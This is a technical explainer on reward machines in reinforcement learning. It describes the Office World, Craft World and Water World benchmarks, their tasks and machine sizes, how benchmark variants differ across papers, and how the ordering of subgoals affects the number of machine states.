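# The Office, Craft and Water World Benchmarks for Reward Machines

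## Rewards that depend on history, and the machines that describe them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that computes those rewards. It changes state in response to events, so the reward can depend on what has happened so far in the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. Researchers who build on it often test their methods in three simulated worlds: Office World, a floor plan divided into squares; Craft World, a grid loosely modelled on the game Minecraft; and Water World, a box of moving coloured balls.

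The simplest task in Office World is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid 12 squares wide and 9 high. It picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee square and delivers it by stepping on the office square. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts on square (4, 6), steps left to the coffee at (3, 6), steps back to the right, and then goes down twice, through (4, 5), to the office at (4, 4). The last step earns a reward of 1. An agent that went straight down from the start would earn 0 for the same last step, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), because it has no coffee. The reward therefore cannot be determined from the agent's action and the squares it leaves and enters.

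### The standard model, and where coffee breaks it

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states.

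A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Discounting multiplies each reward by γ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the coffee reward, which arrives on the fourth action, is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the start. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards.

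The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Under the best policy, Q-values satisfy Bellman's equation:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the action might lead to. Many learning methods adjust their estimates to bring them closer to satisfying this equality.

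If the state is only the agent's square, the equation has no single correct value of r for the step into the office, because r is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. A policy with one fixed action per square also cannot follow the route above, which passes through (4, 6) twice and requires "left" the first time and "down" the second.

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gave this situation its standard name, the decision process with non-Markovian reward (NMRDP). An NMRDP has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an MDP, but its reward is a function of the whole sequence of states visited so far, so policies map histories to actions. Usage still varies, and *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) keeps the name MDP but widens the definition so that the reward function takes the full history of states and actions.

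The definition alone is of little practical use, because there are infinitely many possible histories and nobody can list the reward for each one in a table. We need a finite description of which histories earn a reward, and a reward machine is one such description.

### How a reward machine works

A reward machine reads events instead of reading squares directly. An event is a named fact, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine" or "the agent is on a decoration". After each step, a labelling function L returns the set of events that are true. For most squares in Office World, this set is empty.

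The machine itself has five parts in the version of Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022), in *Reward Machines*:

- a finite set U of machine states;
- an initial state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode;
- a state-transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the events just read and returns the next machine state;
- a reward function δᵣ.

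The 2018 and 2022 papers attach rewards in slightly different places. In the 2018 version, δᵣ took the old and new machine states, so the reward belonged to the transition. There were no terminal states, and the labelling function took only the state the agent had just entered. In the 2022 version, the labelling function takes the whole step (s, a, s′), and δᵣ takes only the machine state that the agent is leaving. In both papers, δᵣ returns a reward function over (s, a, s′), which may be more elaborate than a single number. The later form therefore loses nothing, because the reward can still depend on which transition the step triggers. For tasks like coffee delivery, both papers mostly use "simple" reward machines, in which each transition gives a plain number. Recent work often returns to rewards on transitions, including Parac and colleagues' paper and *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward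 machines from task descriptions in ordinary language. Both also single out one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for failure.

In the 2018 paper's coffee task, the agent must deliver coffee without breaking any of the building's decorations, which break if it steps on them. The reward machine for this task has four states.

| Machine state | Events read | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
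| u₀: no coffee yet | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | u₂ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: carrying coffee | office | u₃ | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration, no office | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂: decoration broken | anything | u₂ | 0 |
| u₃: coffee delivered | anything | u₃ | 0 |

On the route from (4, 6), the machine runs as follows.

| Action | New square | Events | Machine state | Reward |
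|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | – |
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | u₁ → u₃ | 1 |

The agent that walks straight down reaches the office while the machine is still in u₀. That state has no rule for the office, so the machine stays there and gives a reward of 0. If a decoration stood on (4, 5), the agent that had fetched coffee would break it on the third action and send the machine to u₂. Its next step, into the office, would then earn 0, as would every later step.

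The designer decides how harshly to penalize breaking a decoration. In the 2018 machine, the agent can keep walking in u₂ but can earn no further reward. In the 2022 version, breaking a decoration leads to a terminal state, which ends the episode at once. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines by Alechina and Logan, uses a related task with both coffee and mail and gives a reward of minus infinity for touching a decoration.

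### Pairing the two states

The coffee reward stops depending on history once the state is the pair (s, u), where s is the agent's square and u is the machine state. The step from (4, 5) down to (4, 4) now always gives a reward of 1 from u₁ and 0 from the other three machine states. The conflict at (4, 6) disappears too. With γ = 0.9, the best action at (4, 6) in u₀ is "left", with a Q-value of about 0.73. In u₁ it is "down", with a Q-value of 0.9, because the reward is only two actions away.

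These pairs form an ordinary MDP, called the product MDP (many papers say "cross-product"). For the coffee task it has 108 squares times 4 machine states, or 432 states. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the state that δᵤ gives for the events of that step, and zero otherwise. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, write the same rule as a product of two factors, one for the environment and one for the machine. The environment's factor does not depend on u, so carrying coffee affects the reward for a step but not where the step leads.

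Working with pairs in place of full histories loses nothing if the larger process is equivalent to the original. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006; posted online in 2011) define this equivalence in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, adapting the conditions from Bacchus and colleagues. Every state of the larger process is a copy of an original state with some record of the past attached. The larger process must begin in a copy of the original start state and offer the same actions. Whenever the original can move from s₁ to s₂, every copy of s₁ must have exactly one matching move, to a copy of s₂, with the same probability for each action. The rewards must also agree at every step along any two matching sequences of states.

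If these conditions hold, a policy for the larger MDP translates into a history-dependent policy for the original NMRDP with the same expected discounted return. Bacchus and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy for the larger MDP therefore gives a policy for the NMRDP that is optimal among all those that can use the entire history. In the coffee task, an agent needs to remember only which of four states the machine is in.

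The guarantee on rewards applies only to sequences that begin in the right copy of the start state. An agent that began an episode at (4, 6) with its machine already in u₁ would be rewarded for coffee it had never fetched.

The equivalence also requires the agent to see the environment's state, here its own square, and to know the machine's state. If the agent has the machine and the labelling function, it can start in u₀ and update u itself after every step. Bacchus and colleagues make the same point about their own construction, where observing the ordinary states is enough. Alternatively, something outside the agent can report u. Trapasso and colleagues' main algorithm receives the current machine state at each step, but not the transition rules. They leave aside the harder problem of an agent that has neither the rules nor the report.

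The events must also carry enough information. Parac and colleagues explicitly require the trace, the sequence of event sets in an episode, to determine both the reward and whether the episode has ended. If the labelling function never output a coffee event, the successful route and the straight walk down would both yield a few empty sets followed by "office", and no machine could determine from those events alone whether coffee had been fetched.

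### From planning to learning

The idea of enlarging the state is much older than reward machines. It comes from planning, where the transition probabilities are known and the task is to compute a good policy. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues gave the example of rewarding a coffee delivery only if someone had asked for coffee beforehand, perhaps within a fixed number of steps. Adding the right memory to the state by hand takes ingenuity, especially if the state space is to stay small, so they wrote rewards as formulas in a temporal logic of the past and gave an algorithm that builds the enlarged MDP automatically. The enlarged MDP can have many more states than the original. For example, a reward for "P was true n steps ago" requires the state to remember n yes-or-no facts, which multiplies the number of states by up to 2ⁿ.

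Thiébaux and colleagues released NMRDPP, the first reported software for solving problems with history-dependent rewards, and used a logic that looks forward in time. Their method builds the enlarged states only as a search reaches them, so it can skip parts of the state space that the search never needs. They illustrate equivalence with a two-state process that gives a reward only the first time a fact p becomes true. Adding one bit to record whether p has ever held turns the two states into four, only one of which carries a reward.

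By 2018, the construction looked very much like the product MDP above. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) translates each reward formula into a finite automaton and pairs the automata's states with the environment's. If the original MDP has no redundant states and every automaton is as small as possible, the resulting MDP is also as small as possible. The paper names reinforcement learning as future work.

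Toro Icarte and colleagues made that move in the same year. Their agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience. They argue that because somebody has to program the reward function, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. An agent that can see the four states of the coffee task's reward machine knows before it takes a step that the task has two stages. Showing the agent this structure seems to me the novelty of the 2018 paper, since the pairing of states was by then more than twenty years old.

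### Two close relatives

A temporal logic formula and a reward machine can describe the same task and are easy to confuse. In the logic that Brafman and colleagues start from, the coffee task can be written as G ¬d ∧ F (c ∧ F o), which means that the agent never reaches a decoration and at some point reaches coffee, with the office at that point or later. A formula of this kind is either true or false of a given history, and doesn't specify the size or timing of a reward. Brafman and colleagues attach a number to each formula and give that reward after every step at which the history so far makes the formula true. Under that rule, an agent that had delivered its coffee would keep receiving 1 per step for as long as it broke nothing and the episode continued. Giving the reward only once requires a more careful formula or an end to the episode. The reward machine does this by attaching the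 reward to a single transition, from u₁ to u₃. A reward machine can also give different rewards for successive subtasks, as in an Office World task in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that gives 1, 2 and 10 for subtasks reached in the right order.

Formulas are often shorter and easier to write than machines, so people write formulas and translate them into machines. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed reward machines as a common target for several languages for writing such formulas, so that one set of learning methods could serve them all. Alechina and Logan warn that the machine's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although Brafman and colleagues report that the automata usually stay manageable. Finite machines also have limits, such as being unable to keep an unbounded count.

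Partial observability, in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world, also calls for memory but is a different kind of difficulty. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms off a hallway. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two. The agent sees only the room it is in and earns 1 for eating the cookie. The reward is Markovian in the true state, but the agent doesn't know where the cookie is. Even a complete record of its past would not tell it, because just after the button press the cookie could be in either room. In the coffee task, the agent sees the whole map and could have recorded the missing fact at the time.

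Trapasso and colleagues class the coffee kind of problem as partially observable too if the machine's state is hidden and its rules are unknown. But the two kinds differ in whether a machine that gives the correct rewards also stores enough for the agent to act optimally. A machine with one state can give the cookie reward correctly, since eating the cookie is itself an event, but it stores nothing that would help the agent find one. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues need four states to make the problem Markovian over pairs of observation and machine state: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the first, and a cookie in the second. In Office World, where the agent sees its square and the moves are Markovian, any machine that gives the correct rewards on every history already stores enough for the agent to act optimally.

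## The three environments and their tasks

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their 2018 learning method in all three worlds. Office World and Craft World are grids, while positions and velocities in Water World are real numbers. The tasks are similar in all three. The agent must make certain events happen in an acceptable order, and it earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing before that.

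### Office World

The original Office World is one fixed map of 12 by 9 squares, divided by walls into rooms. It has two coffee squares, one mail square, one office, six decorations, and four squares marked A, B, C and D towards the corners. Moves are deterministic, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. Finding the exact position of each wall requires the code that Toro Icarte and colleagues have published.

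The eight events are coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D. An event is true when the agent stands on a matching square, so at most one is true at a time. The map never changes, so a coffee square remains one after the agent visits it. The environment's state is therefore just the agent's square.

Toro Icarte and colleagues list four tasks in the supplement to the 2018 paper, all of which also forbid stepping on a decoration. The last column below gives the size of the smallest machine for each task in the 2018 format, with one state for success and one for a broken decoration.

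| Task | What the agent must do | Machine states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliver coffee to the office | 4 |
| 2 | Deliver mail to the office | 4 |
| 3 | Visit A, B, C and D, in that order | 6 |
| 4 | Deliver both coffee and mail, collected in either order | 6 |

In task 4, the agent must have both items when it reaches the office. Arriving with only one has no effect, and the agent can go back for the other.

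The patrol in task 3 has two versions, and both appear in the 2018 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues. The reward machine they draw never finishes, because reaching D gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to its initial state, so the agent can patrol again. In their experiments, the patrol ends at D. Episodes in that paper also stop after a maximum number of steps.

The map is designed so that the coffee square nearest to the agent is not on the shortest complete route to the office. An agent that fetches coffee as fast as it can will therefore take longer to deliver it.

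### How large an Office World task is

The 2018 paper shows a five-state machine for delivering coffee and mail. Its states stand for having nothing, having only coffee, having only mail, having both, and having delivered both. The grid has 108 squares, so the product MDP has at most 108 × 5 = 540 states. With four actions per state, a complete Q-table has 540 × 4 = 2,160 entries.

That drawing leaves out the rule about decorations. Adding a sixth state for a broken decoration raises the limits to 648 product states and 2,592 Q-values, but many of these product states can never occur. For example, the agent cannot be on the mail square while the machine is waiting for mail, because stepping there changes the machine's state. If the episode also ends on delivery or on a broken decoration, as in the 2022 version, the agent chooses an action only in the following situations.

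| Machine state | Squares the agent cannot be on | Squares left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 decorations, 2 coffee, 1 mail | 99 |
| Coffee only | 6 decorations, 1 mail | 101 |
| Mail only | 6 decorations, 2 coffee | 100 |
| Both | 6 decorations, 1 office | 101 |

The hardest of the four tasks has 401 pairs and 1,604 Q-values. Given the transition probabilities, a computer can find the best policy almost instantly. Toro Icarte and colleagues precomputed the optimal policies this way and compared their learning methods against them. Because the optimal policies are known, Office World is useful for measuring how much experience a learner needs, but it requires very little memory or computation.

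### Craft World and the question of the inventory

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) introduced Craft World to test a method that learns from "sketches", which are short ordered lists of named subtasks. The agent interacts with an object on the grid by facing it and taking a USE action. Using a raw material, such as wood, adds it to the agent's inventory, and using a crafting station combines or transforms items in the inventory. Some goals also require tools. To reach a gold nugget across water, for example, the agent must gather wood and iron, turn them into a bridge, and use the bridge to cross. As in the later reward-machine experiments, the agent gets a reward only for reaching the final goal.

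Toro Icarte and colleagues adopted ten of these tasks and rewrote them as reward machines. A sketch has to put its subtasks in one fixed order, so they removed the orderings that the tasks did not need. They tested on ten randomly generated maps, and the agent had to learn all ten tasks on each map. The machine sizes below are again for the smallest possible machine, with one state for the completed task.

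| Task | Events, in order | Freedom in the order | Machine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make plank | wood, toolshed | none | 3 |
| Make stick | wood, workbench | none | 3 |
| Make cloth | grass, factory | none | 3 |
| Make rope | grass, toolshed | none | 3 |
| Make bridge | iron, wood, factory | iron and wood in either order | 5 |
| Make bed | wood, toolshed, grass, workbench | grass at any time before the workbench | 7 |
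| Make axe | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed | iron at any time before the toolshed | 7 |
| Make shears | wood, workbench, iron, workbench | iron at any time before the last use of the workbench | 7 |
| Get gold | iron, wood, factory, bridge | iron and wood in either order | 6 |
| Get gem | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed, axe | iron at any time before the toolshed | 8 |

The bed, for example, needs seven states. The agent may have no wood, have wood, or have taken the wood to the toolshed. In each case it may or may not have grass, which makes six states, and the seventh is for the finished bed.

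It is unclear whether the reward-machine version keeps the inventory. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe raw materials that the agent can extract and use to make new objects, but they don't mention an inventory or a USE action in either paper. This matters because an observable inventory already stores part of the history. In the plank task, for example, if the state includes the inventory, an agent at the toolshed can see whether it has wood. The reward for making a plank then depends only on the current state and action, so the task is an ordinary MDP and needs no reward machine. If the state is only the agent's position on the grid, the reward machine is the agent's only record of having collected wood.

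In the bridge task, the reward machine's state and the inventory record overlapping information. Before the bridge is finished, the machine has four states: neither material, iron only, wood only, and both. An inventory with one entry for iron and one for wood has the same four possibilities. Pairing the two gives 16 combinations, but only four occur if the agent starts with nothing and gathers only these two materials.

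Tracking events can also give a different result from tracking an inventory. If the agent collects wood, visits the workbench, and then goes to the toolshed, the machine for "make plank" gives its reward at the toolshed, because the supplement to the 2018 paper allows any other events between those of a task. In a game with an inventory, the workbench may already have turned the wood into a stick, leaving none for the plank.

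In Andreas and colleagues' game, an agent can cross water only after building a bridge. If the state left out the inventory, the same move from the same square could lead to different places depending on the agent's past, but reward machines allow only the rewards to depend on the past. A version without an inventory would therefore have to treat "use bridge" and "use axe" as places to visit, like the coffee square in Office World, rather than as tools that open up new parts of the map.

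At least one later version comes close to this simpler design. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), the agent has the same four moves in Craft World as in Office World, with no USE action.

Whether the agent can see its inventory probably matters little for the comparisons that Toro Icarte and colleagues made. All their methods, including ordinary Q-learning, received the machine's state along with the environment's state, so they already had the memory an inventory would supply. Adding one would mainly have made the tables larger. An inventory matters much more when the agent must learn the reward machine, because seeing the inventory leaves it less to discover.

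One baseline agent in Xu and colleagues' experiments receives a list of yes-or-no entries recording which events have happened so far in the episode. Once an entry is marked "yes", it stays that way. This is enough for simple tasks such as fetching coffee and then going to the office. But another task is to visit the office, get coffee, return to the office, and then go to the mail room. After the agent has collected the coffee, "office" and "coffee" are both marked "yes", and returning to the office changes neither entry. When the agent reaches the mail room, it cannot tell from the list whether it went back to the office first, so the reward still depends on history that the list leaves out. A reward machine for the task has one more state to record the return to the office.

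### Water World

The coloured balls in Water World's two-dimensional box move in straight lines at constant speed and bounce off the edges. The agent is a white ball, and each of its four actions increases its velocity in one of the four main directions. It has momentum, so turning round takes several actions. Touching a ball triggers one of six events, depending on the ball's colour: red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow.

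Toro Icarte and colleagues based this world on WaterWorld, a demonstration that Andrej Karpathy published online in 2015. They changed it so that the agent observes the full state of the box and receives a reward that depends on its task. Without full observation, the agent would also need memory to keep track of balls out of sight.

The agent receives the position and velocity of each ball relative to its own, along with its own position and velocity in the box. Positions and velocities each take two numbers, so the state of a box with n other balls has 4n + 4 numbers. With just one ball of each colour, the state has 28 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals would produce 10²⁸ cells, compared with 108 squares in Office World. No agent could fill in a table of that size, so Toro Icarte and colleagues used neural networks to estimate the Q-values instead.

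These numbers do not encode which colours the agent has already touched, so the reward still depends on history. The ten tasks below use the 2018 numbering.

| Task | What the agent must touch | Machine states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, then green | 3 |
| 2 | blue, then cyan | 3 |
| 3 | magenta, then yellow | 3 |
| 4 | the pairs from tasks 1 and 2 | 9 |
| 5 | the pairs from tasks 2 and 3 | 9 |
| 6 | the pairs from tasks 1 and 3 | 9 |
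| 7 | all three pairs | 27 |
| 8 | red, green, blue; and cyan, magenta, yellow | 16 |
| 9 | red, green, blue, touching no other colour | 5 |
| 10 | cyan, magenta, yellow, touching no other colour | 5 |

In tasks 4 to 8, the agent must follow the order within each pair or triple, but it can switch between them at any time. This freedom makes the machines large. Each pair has three stages (not started, first colour touched, finished), so three independent pairs need 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

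In the first eight Water World tasks, touching the wrong ball does no harm. Tasks 9 and 10 are "strict", meaning the agent fails if it touches a ball of any colour other than the next in the sequence. Their reward machines are small, with three working states plus one for success and one for failure. Steering is the hard part, because the agent has to avoid most of the moving balls while chasing one of them.

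As in Craft World, the experiments used ten randomly generated maps.

### The same names for different environments

Toro Icarte and colleagues changed the benchmarks between their 2018 and 2022 papers. They added a rule that a broken decoration ends the episode, and they swapped Water World tasks 9 and 10. The 2022 paper includes a separate experiment on Water World task 10 alone, which uses red, green and blue. In the 2018 list, task 10 uses cyan, magenta and yellow.

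Other researchers have made larger changes, especially to Office World.

| Version | Maps | Movement | Breaking a decoration | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2018 | 12 × 9 | always as intended | no further reward | the four above |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022 | 12 × 9 | always as intended | episode ends, reward 0 | the same four |
| Xu and colleagues | 12 × 9 | 10% chance of slipping sideways | not part of the tasks | four, two of them new |
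| Trapasso and colleagues | 12 × 9, 12 × 12 and 15 × 15 | 20% chance of slipping sideways | episode ends, reward −100 | the same four and a longer one |

In Xu and colleagues' version, the agent slips to each of the two neighbouring sides with probability 0.05. This version has two new tasks. In the one described above, the agent visits the office twice. In the other, it delivers coffee first to the office and then to a front desk, which is not on the original map.

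They also changed Craft World. Their grid measures 21 by 21 squares, and they use four tasks: plank, stick, bow and bridge. Bow is not among the ten tasks above. For the plank, they rule out using the toolshed before collecting wood, which the original task allows. The bridge keeps its name but has a different recipe. The agent must get wood, then iron, then wood again, and then use the factory. This strict order makes the bridge machine a chain of five states. With 441 squares, the product MDP has at most 2,205 states and 8,820 Q-values, about four times as many as the five-state task in Office World.

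Trapasso and colleagues' longest regular task combines most of the others. The agent visits A, B, C and D in order, collects coffee and mail in either order, and then goes to the office. They count eight states in the task's reward machine, which gives 1,800 product states and 7,200 Q-values on the 15 by 15 map. They also number the delivery of both items as task 3 and the patrol as task 4, the reverse of the original numbering. Two other maps are used for special tasks. One is an empty 10 by 10 grid from earlier work by other researchers. The other is a 15 by 15 maze with two coffee machines, where delivering coffee earns 1,000 if it comes from the better machine and 1 if it comes from the ordinary one.

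The software package *gym subgoal automata* contains Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' versions of Office World and Water World. It can generate a random office map from a seed number, so two studies of "deliver coffee" may use different floor plans. The package builds heavily on the original reward-machine code and keeps the rule against stepping on decorations. In the Office World task from the 2026 paper on symbolic reward machines, an agent can collect part of the reward without finishing the task, which is impossible in the original tasks.

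### What the changes do to comparisons

Small differences in the chance of slipping change the problem considerably. An agent completes a 20-step route without slipping about 12% of the time if it has a 10% chance of slipping at each step, and about 1% of the time if that chance is 20%. In the original Office World, the agent can learn one fixed route and follow it exactly, but in the noisy versions it also has to learn what to do on the squares beside the route.

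The penalty for breaking decorations can change which route is best. Suppose the agent can either pass a decoration, with a 10% chance of slipping onto it, or take a safe detour that is two steps longer. If breaking the decoration only forfeits the final reward, passing it keeps 90% of the expected reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour keeps 0.9² = 81%, so the agent should take the risk. If breaking the decoration also carries a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 10, which is ten times the reward for the whole task, so the agent should take the detour.

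Trapasso and colleagues calculated the best policy for each of their tasks from the true transition probabilities. On the original map, this policy completes the coffee task in only 67% of episodes and their longest regular task in 15%, whereas without noise it would succeed every time.

These success rates are hard to reconcile with a penalty of −100. If the agent broke a decoration in even one episode in fifty, its expected return on the coffee task would be negative, and it would do better to avoid the decorations and never finish. Perhaps most of the failed episodes ran out of time, or perhaps the calculation did not include the penalty. Anyone rebuilding this version would need to resolve this before comparing their results with the original ones.

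A result such as "the method solved Office World in 50,000 steps" means little without the map, the chance of slipping, the penalties and the list of tasks. An average over all the tasks is especially hard to interpret, because adding one long task can change it even if the learner performs exactly as before. Step counts from different papers can be ranked together only if these details match.

The safest comparisons come from researchers who run several methods on the same version, as Trapasso and colleagues do when they test QRM, the learning method from the 2018 paper, on their own maps. Even then, the settings may differ from the original ones. The learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts a Q-value, was 1 in the 2018 grid experiments, 0.5 in the 2022 ones, and 0.1 in Trapasso and colleagues' tests. A rate of 1 replaces the old estimate at every update. That works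 well when each action always has the same result, but when actions can slip, the estimate jumps around with the outcome of the latest step.

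## What subgoal order means in these tasks

A subgoal is an event, or a combination of events, that moves the reward machine towards completing the task. The tasks in the three worlds differ in how much they restrict the order of their subgoals. The patrol in Office World has one acceptable order, the bridge in Craft World has two, and one Water World task has 90. These restrictions determine how many states the machine needs, and therefore how much the agent may have to learn.

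### Kinds of order

The patrol of A, B, C and D is a fixed sequence. Leaving decorations aside, the machine needs five states, one for each number of squares visited in order so far, from zero to four. Stepping on a square too early leaves the state unchanged. If the agent steps on D straight after A, it must still visit B and C and then return to D, so the sequence A, D, B, C, D completes the patrol.

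The bridge is a partial order, meaning that the task fixes the order of some subgoals and leaves others free. Iron and wood must both come before the factory, but either can come first. The machine has five states:

- In u₀, the agent has neither material. Iron leads to u₁ and wood leads to u₂.
- In u₁, it has only iron. Wood leads to u₃.
- In u₂, it has only wood. Iron leads to u₃.
- In u₃, it has both. Using the factory leads to u₄ and earns the reward of 1.
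- In u₄, the bridge is finished.

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. When drawn, the first four states form a diamond whose two paths split at u₀ and meet at u₃. In u₃ the machine no longer stores which material came first, because the remaining work is the same either way. Toro Icarte and colleagues draw a machine of the same shape for delivering coffee and mail, with the office in place of the factory.

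Water World tasks 4 to 8 consist of sequences that the agent can interleave. In task 8, one sequence is red, green, blue and the other is cyan, magenta, yellow. The agent can finish one before starting the other, or switch between them, as in red, cyan, green, magenta, blue, yellow.

Tasks 9 and 10 are strict sequences, in which the agent fails if it touches any color other than the next one. For example, an agent that touches red, blue, green and then blue again completes an ordinary red–green–blue sequence, because the early blue has no effect, but it fails the strict version at the second touch.

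Avoidance rules forbid certain events, such as breaking a decoration, and can accompany any kind of order. A strict sequence is a form of avoidance in which the forbidden events change as the agent makes progress. Breaking a decoration is forbidden throughout the episode, while touching a green ball is forbidden until the agent has touched red, then becomes the goal, and is then forbidden again. Either rule adds only one state to the machine, a failure state.

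### How many states each kind costs

The machines have these sizes because the smallest machine has one state for every set of subgoals the agent could have completed at some point, provided each subgoal has its own event and the only reward comes at the end. For the bridge, the possible sets are nothing, iron alone, wood alone, both materials, and all the subgoals.

In a fixed sequence of n subgoals, the agent can have completed only the first k, where k runs from 0 to n, so the machine needs n + 1 states. If the n subgoals can come in any order, the agent may have completed any subset of them, so the machine needs 2ⁿ states. When a task combines independent sequences, their state counts multiply, so three pairs need 3³ = 27 states and two triples need 4² = 16.

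The table compares four rules for the same six colours. For each rule, it gives the number of orders in which an agent can complete the task by touching each colour once.

| Rule | Acceptable orders | Machine states |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed sequence | 1 | 7 |
| Two interleaved triples (task 8) | 20 | 16 |
| Three interleaved pairs (task 7) | 90 | 27 |
| Any order | 720 | 64 |

The number of states grows as 2ⁿ for n subgoals, which is fast but slower than the number of orders, because the machine stores which subgoals the agent has completed and not the order in which it did so. On the 108 squares of Office World, ten subgoals in a fixed sequence require at most 4,752 Q-values, while ten in any order require up to 442,368.

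A larger machine does not always mean a harder task, because freedom in the order enlarges the machine but also makes the reward easier to find by accident. An agent that touches each of the six colours once, in random order, always completes the unordered task. It completes task 7 one time in eight, task 8 one time in 36, and the fixed sequence one time in 720.

### Policy sketches

Andreas and colleagues' Craft World sketch for the bridge task is "get iron, get wood, use factory". The learner receives no definitions of these names and no signal when it reaches a subgoal.

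Each name has its own small neural network, called a subpolicy, which chooses the agent's actions. A subpolicy can also choose to stop, and then the subpolicy for the next name in the sketch takes over. So the agent has to learn both how to get wood and when to stop. It can learn both because the tasks share names. "Get wood" appears in eight of the ten sketches, and behaviour that helped with only one of those tasks would earn little reward in the others.

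Training begins with the shortest sketches and adds longer ones once the agent's average reward on every current task passes 0.8 out of 1. Tasks with low rewards get more practice. The method also estimates the expected reward separately for each task and situation, to determine whether an action turned out better than usual. When Andreas and colleagues replaced these estimates with a constant, the agent performed less than half as well after 3 million episodes.

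The agent was trained on all ten tasks. In a separate test afterwards, the bed and the axe were left out of training. The table gives the share of attempts that completed the task.

| Method | All ten tasks | New tasks, with a sketch | New tasks, without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpolicies shared through sketches | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| One policy for all tasks, with the sketch as input | 0.49 | 0.01 | – |
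| A separate policy for each task | 0.44 | – | 0.01 |
| Option-critic, which finds its own subpolicies | 0.47 | – | 0.42 |

For the new tasks with a sketch, the agent ran its existing subpolicies in the listed order, with no further training. The score of 0.77 suggests that the "get wood" subpolicy does fetch wood, although nobody defined the name for the learner. The benefit came from giving each name a reusable subpolicy, since the single policy for all tasks also received the sketch but almost never completed a new task.

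Without a sketch, the agent had to learn by trial and error which subpolicy to run next. With eight subpolicies, there are 4,096 possible sequences of four. The agent did about as well as with a sketch, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because without one it could practise the new tasks.

### Why the reward machines dropped some orderings

A reward machine, unlike a sketch, can leave the order of subgoals unspecified, so Toro Icarte and colleagues dropped the sketches' unnecessary orderings. The agent can then choose the order that suits the map.

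Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0) on an open grid, with iron at (0, 2), wood at (4, 1) and the factory at (6, 2). Getting the iron first takes 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 steps, while getting the wood first takes 5 + 5 + 6 = 16. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth about 0.39 at the start for the shorter route and 0.21 for the longer one. If the iron and wood swap places, the agent should get the wood first. The experiments used randomly generated maps, so any fixed order would probably have been slower on some of them.

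Removing the unnecessary orderings adds few states in Craft World. The ten machines would have 42 states in total if every sketch were a fixed sequence, and they have 52 without the unnecessary orderings. The bridge machine grows from four states to five, and the bed machine from five to seven. The increase is small because these tasks never leave more than two subgoals open at once. Allowing the same freedom adds many more states in tasks with many independent subgoals, or with subgoals that are long tasks themselves.

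### Hierarchies of reward machines

One way to keep reward machines small is to build them from other machines. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023), a reward machine can call another, as a program calls a subroutine. The machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and another for leather. When either of these reaches its accepting state, control returns to the book machine. The machine for making a map can call the same paper machine.

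A hierarchy of reward machines can provably need exponentially fewer states than a single equivalent machine. In one example, the lowest machine waits for event a and then event b, and each machine above it calls the one below twice in a row. Every machine has three states, so h levels need 3h states. A single machine for the same task must follow a fixed sequence of 2ʰ events, which takes 2ʰ + 1 states. With ten levels, the hierarchy has 30 states and the single machine has 1,025.

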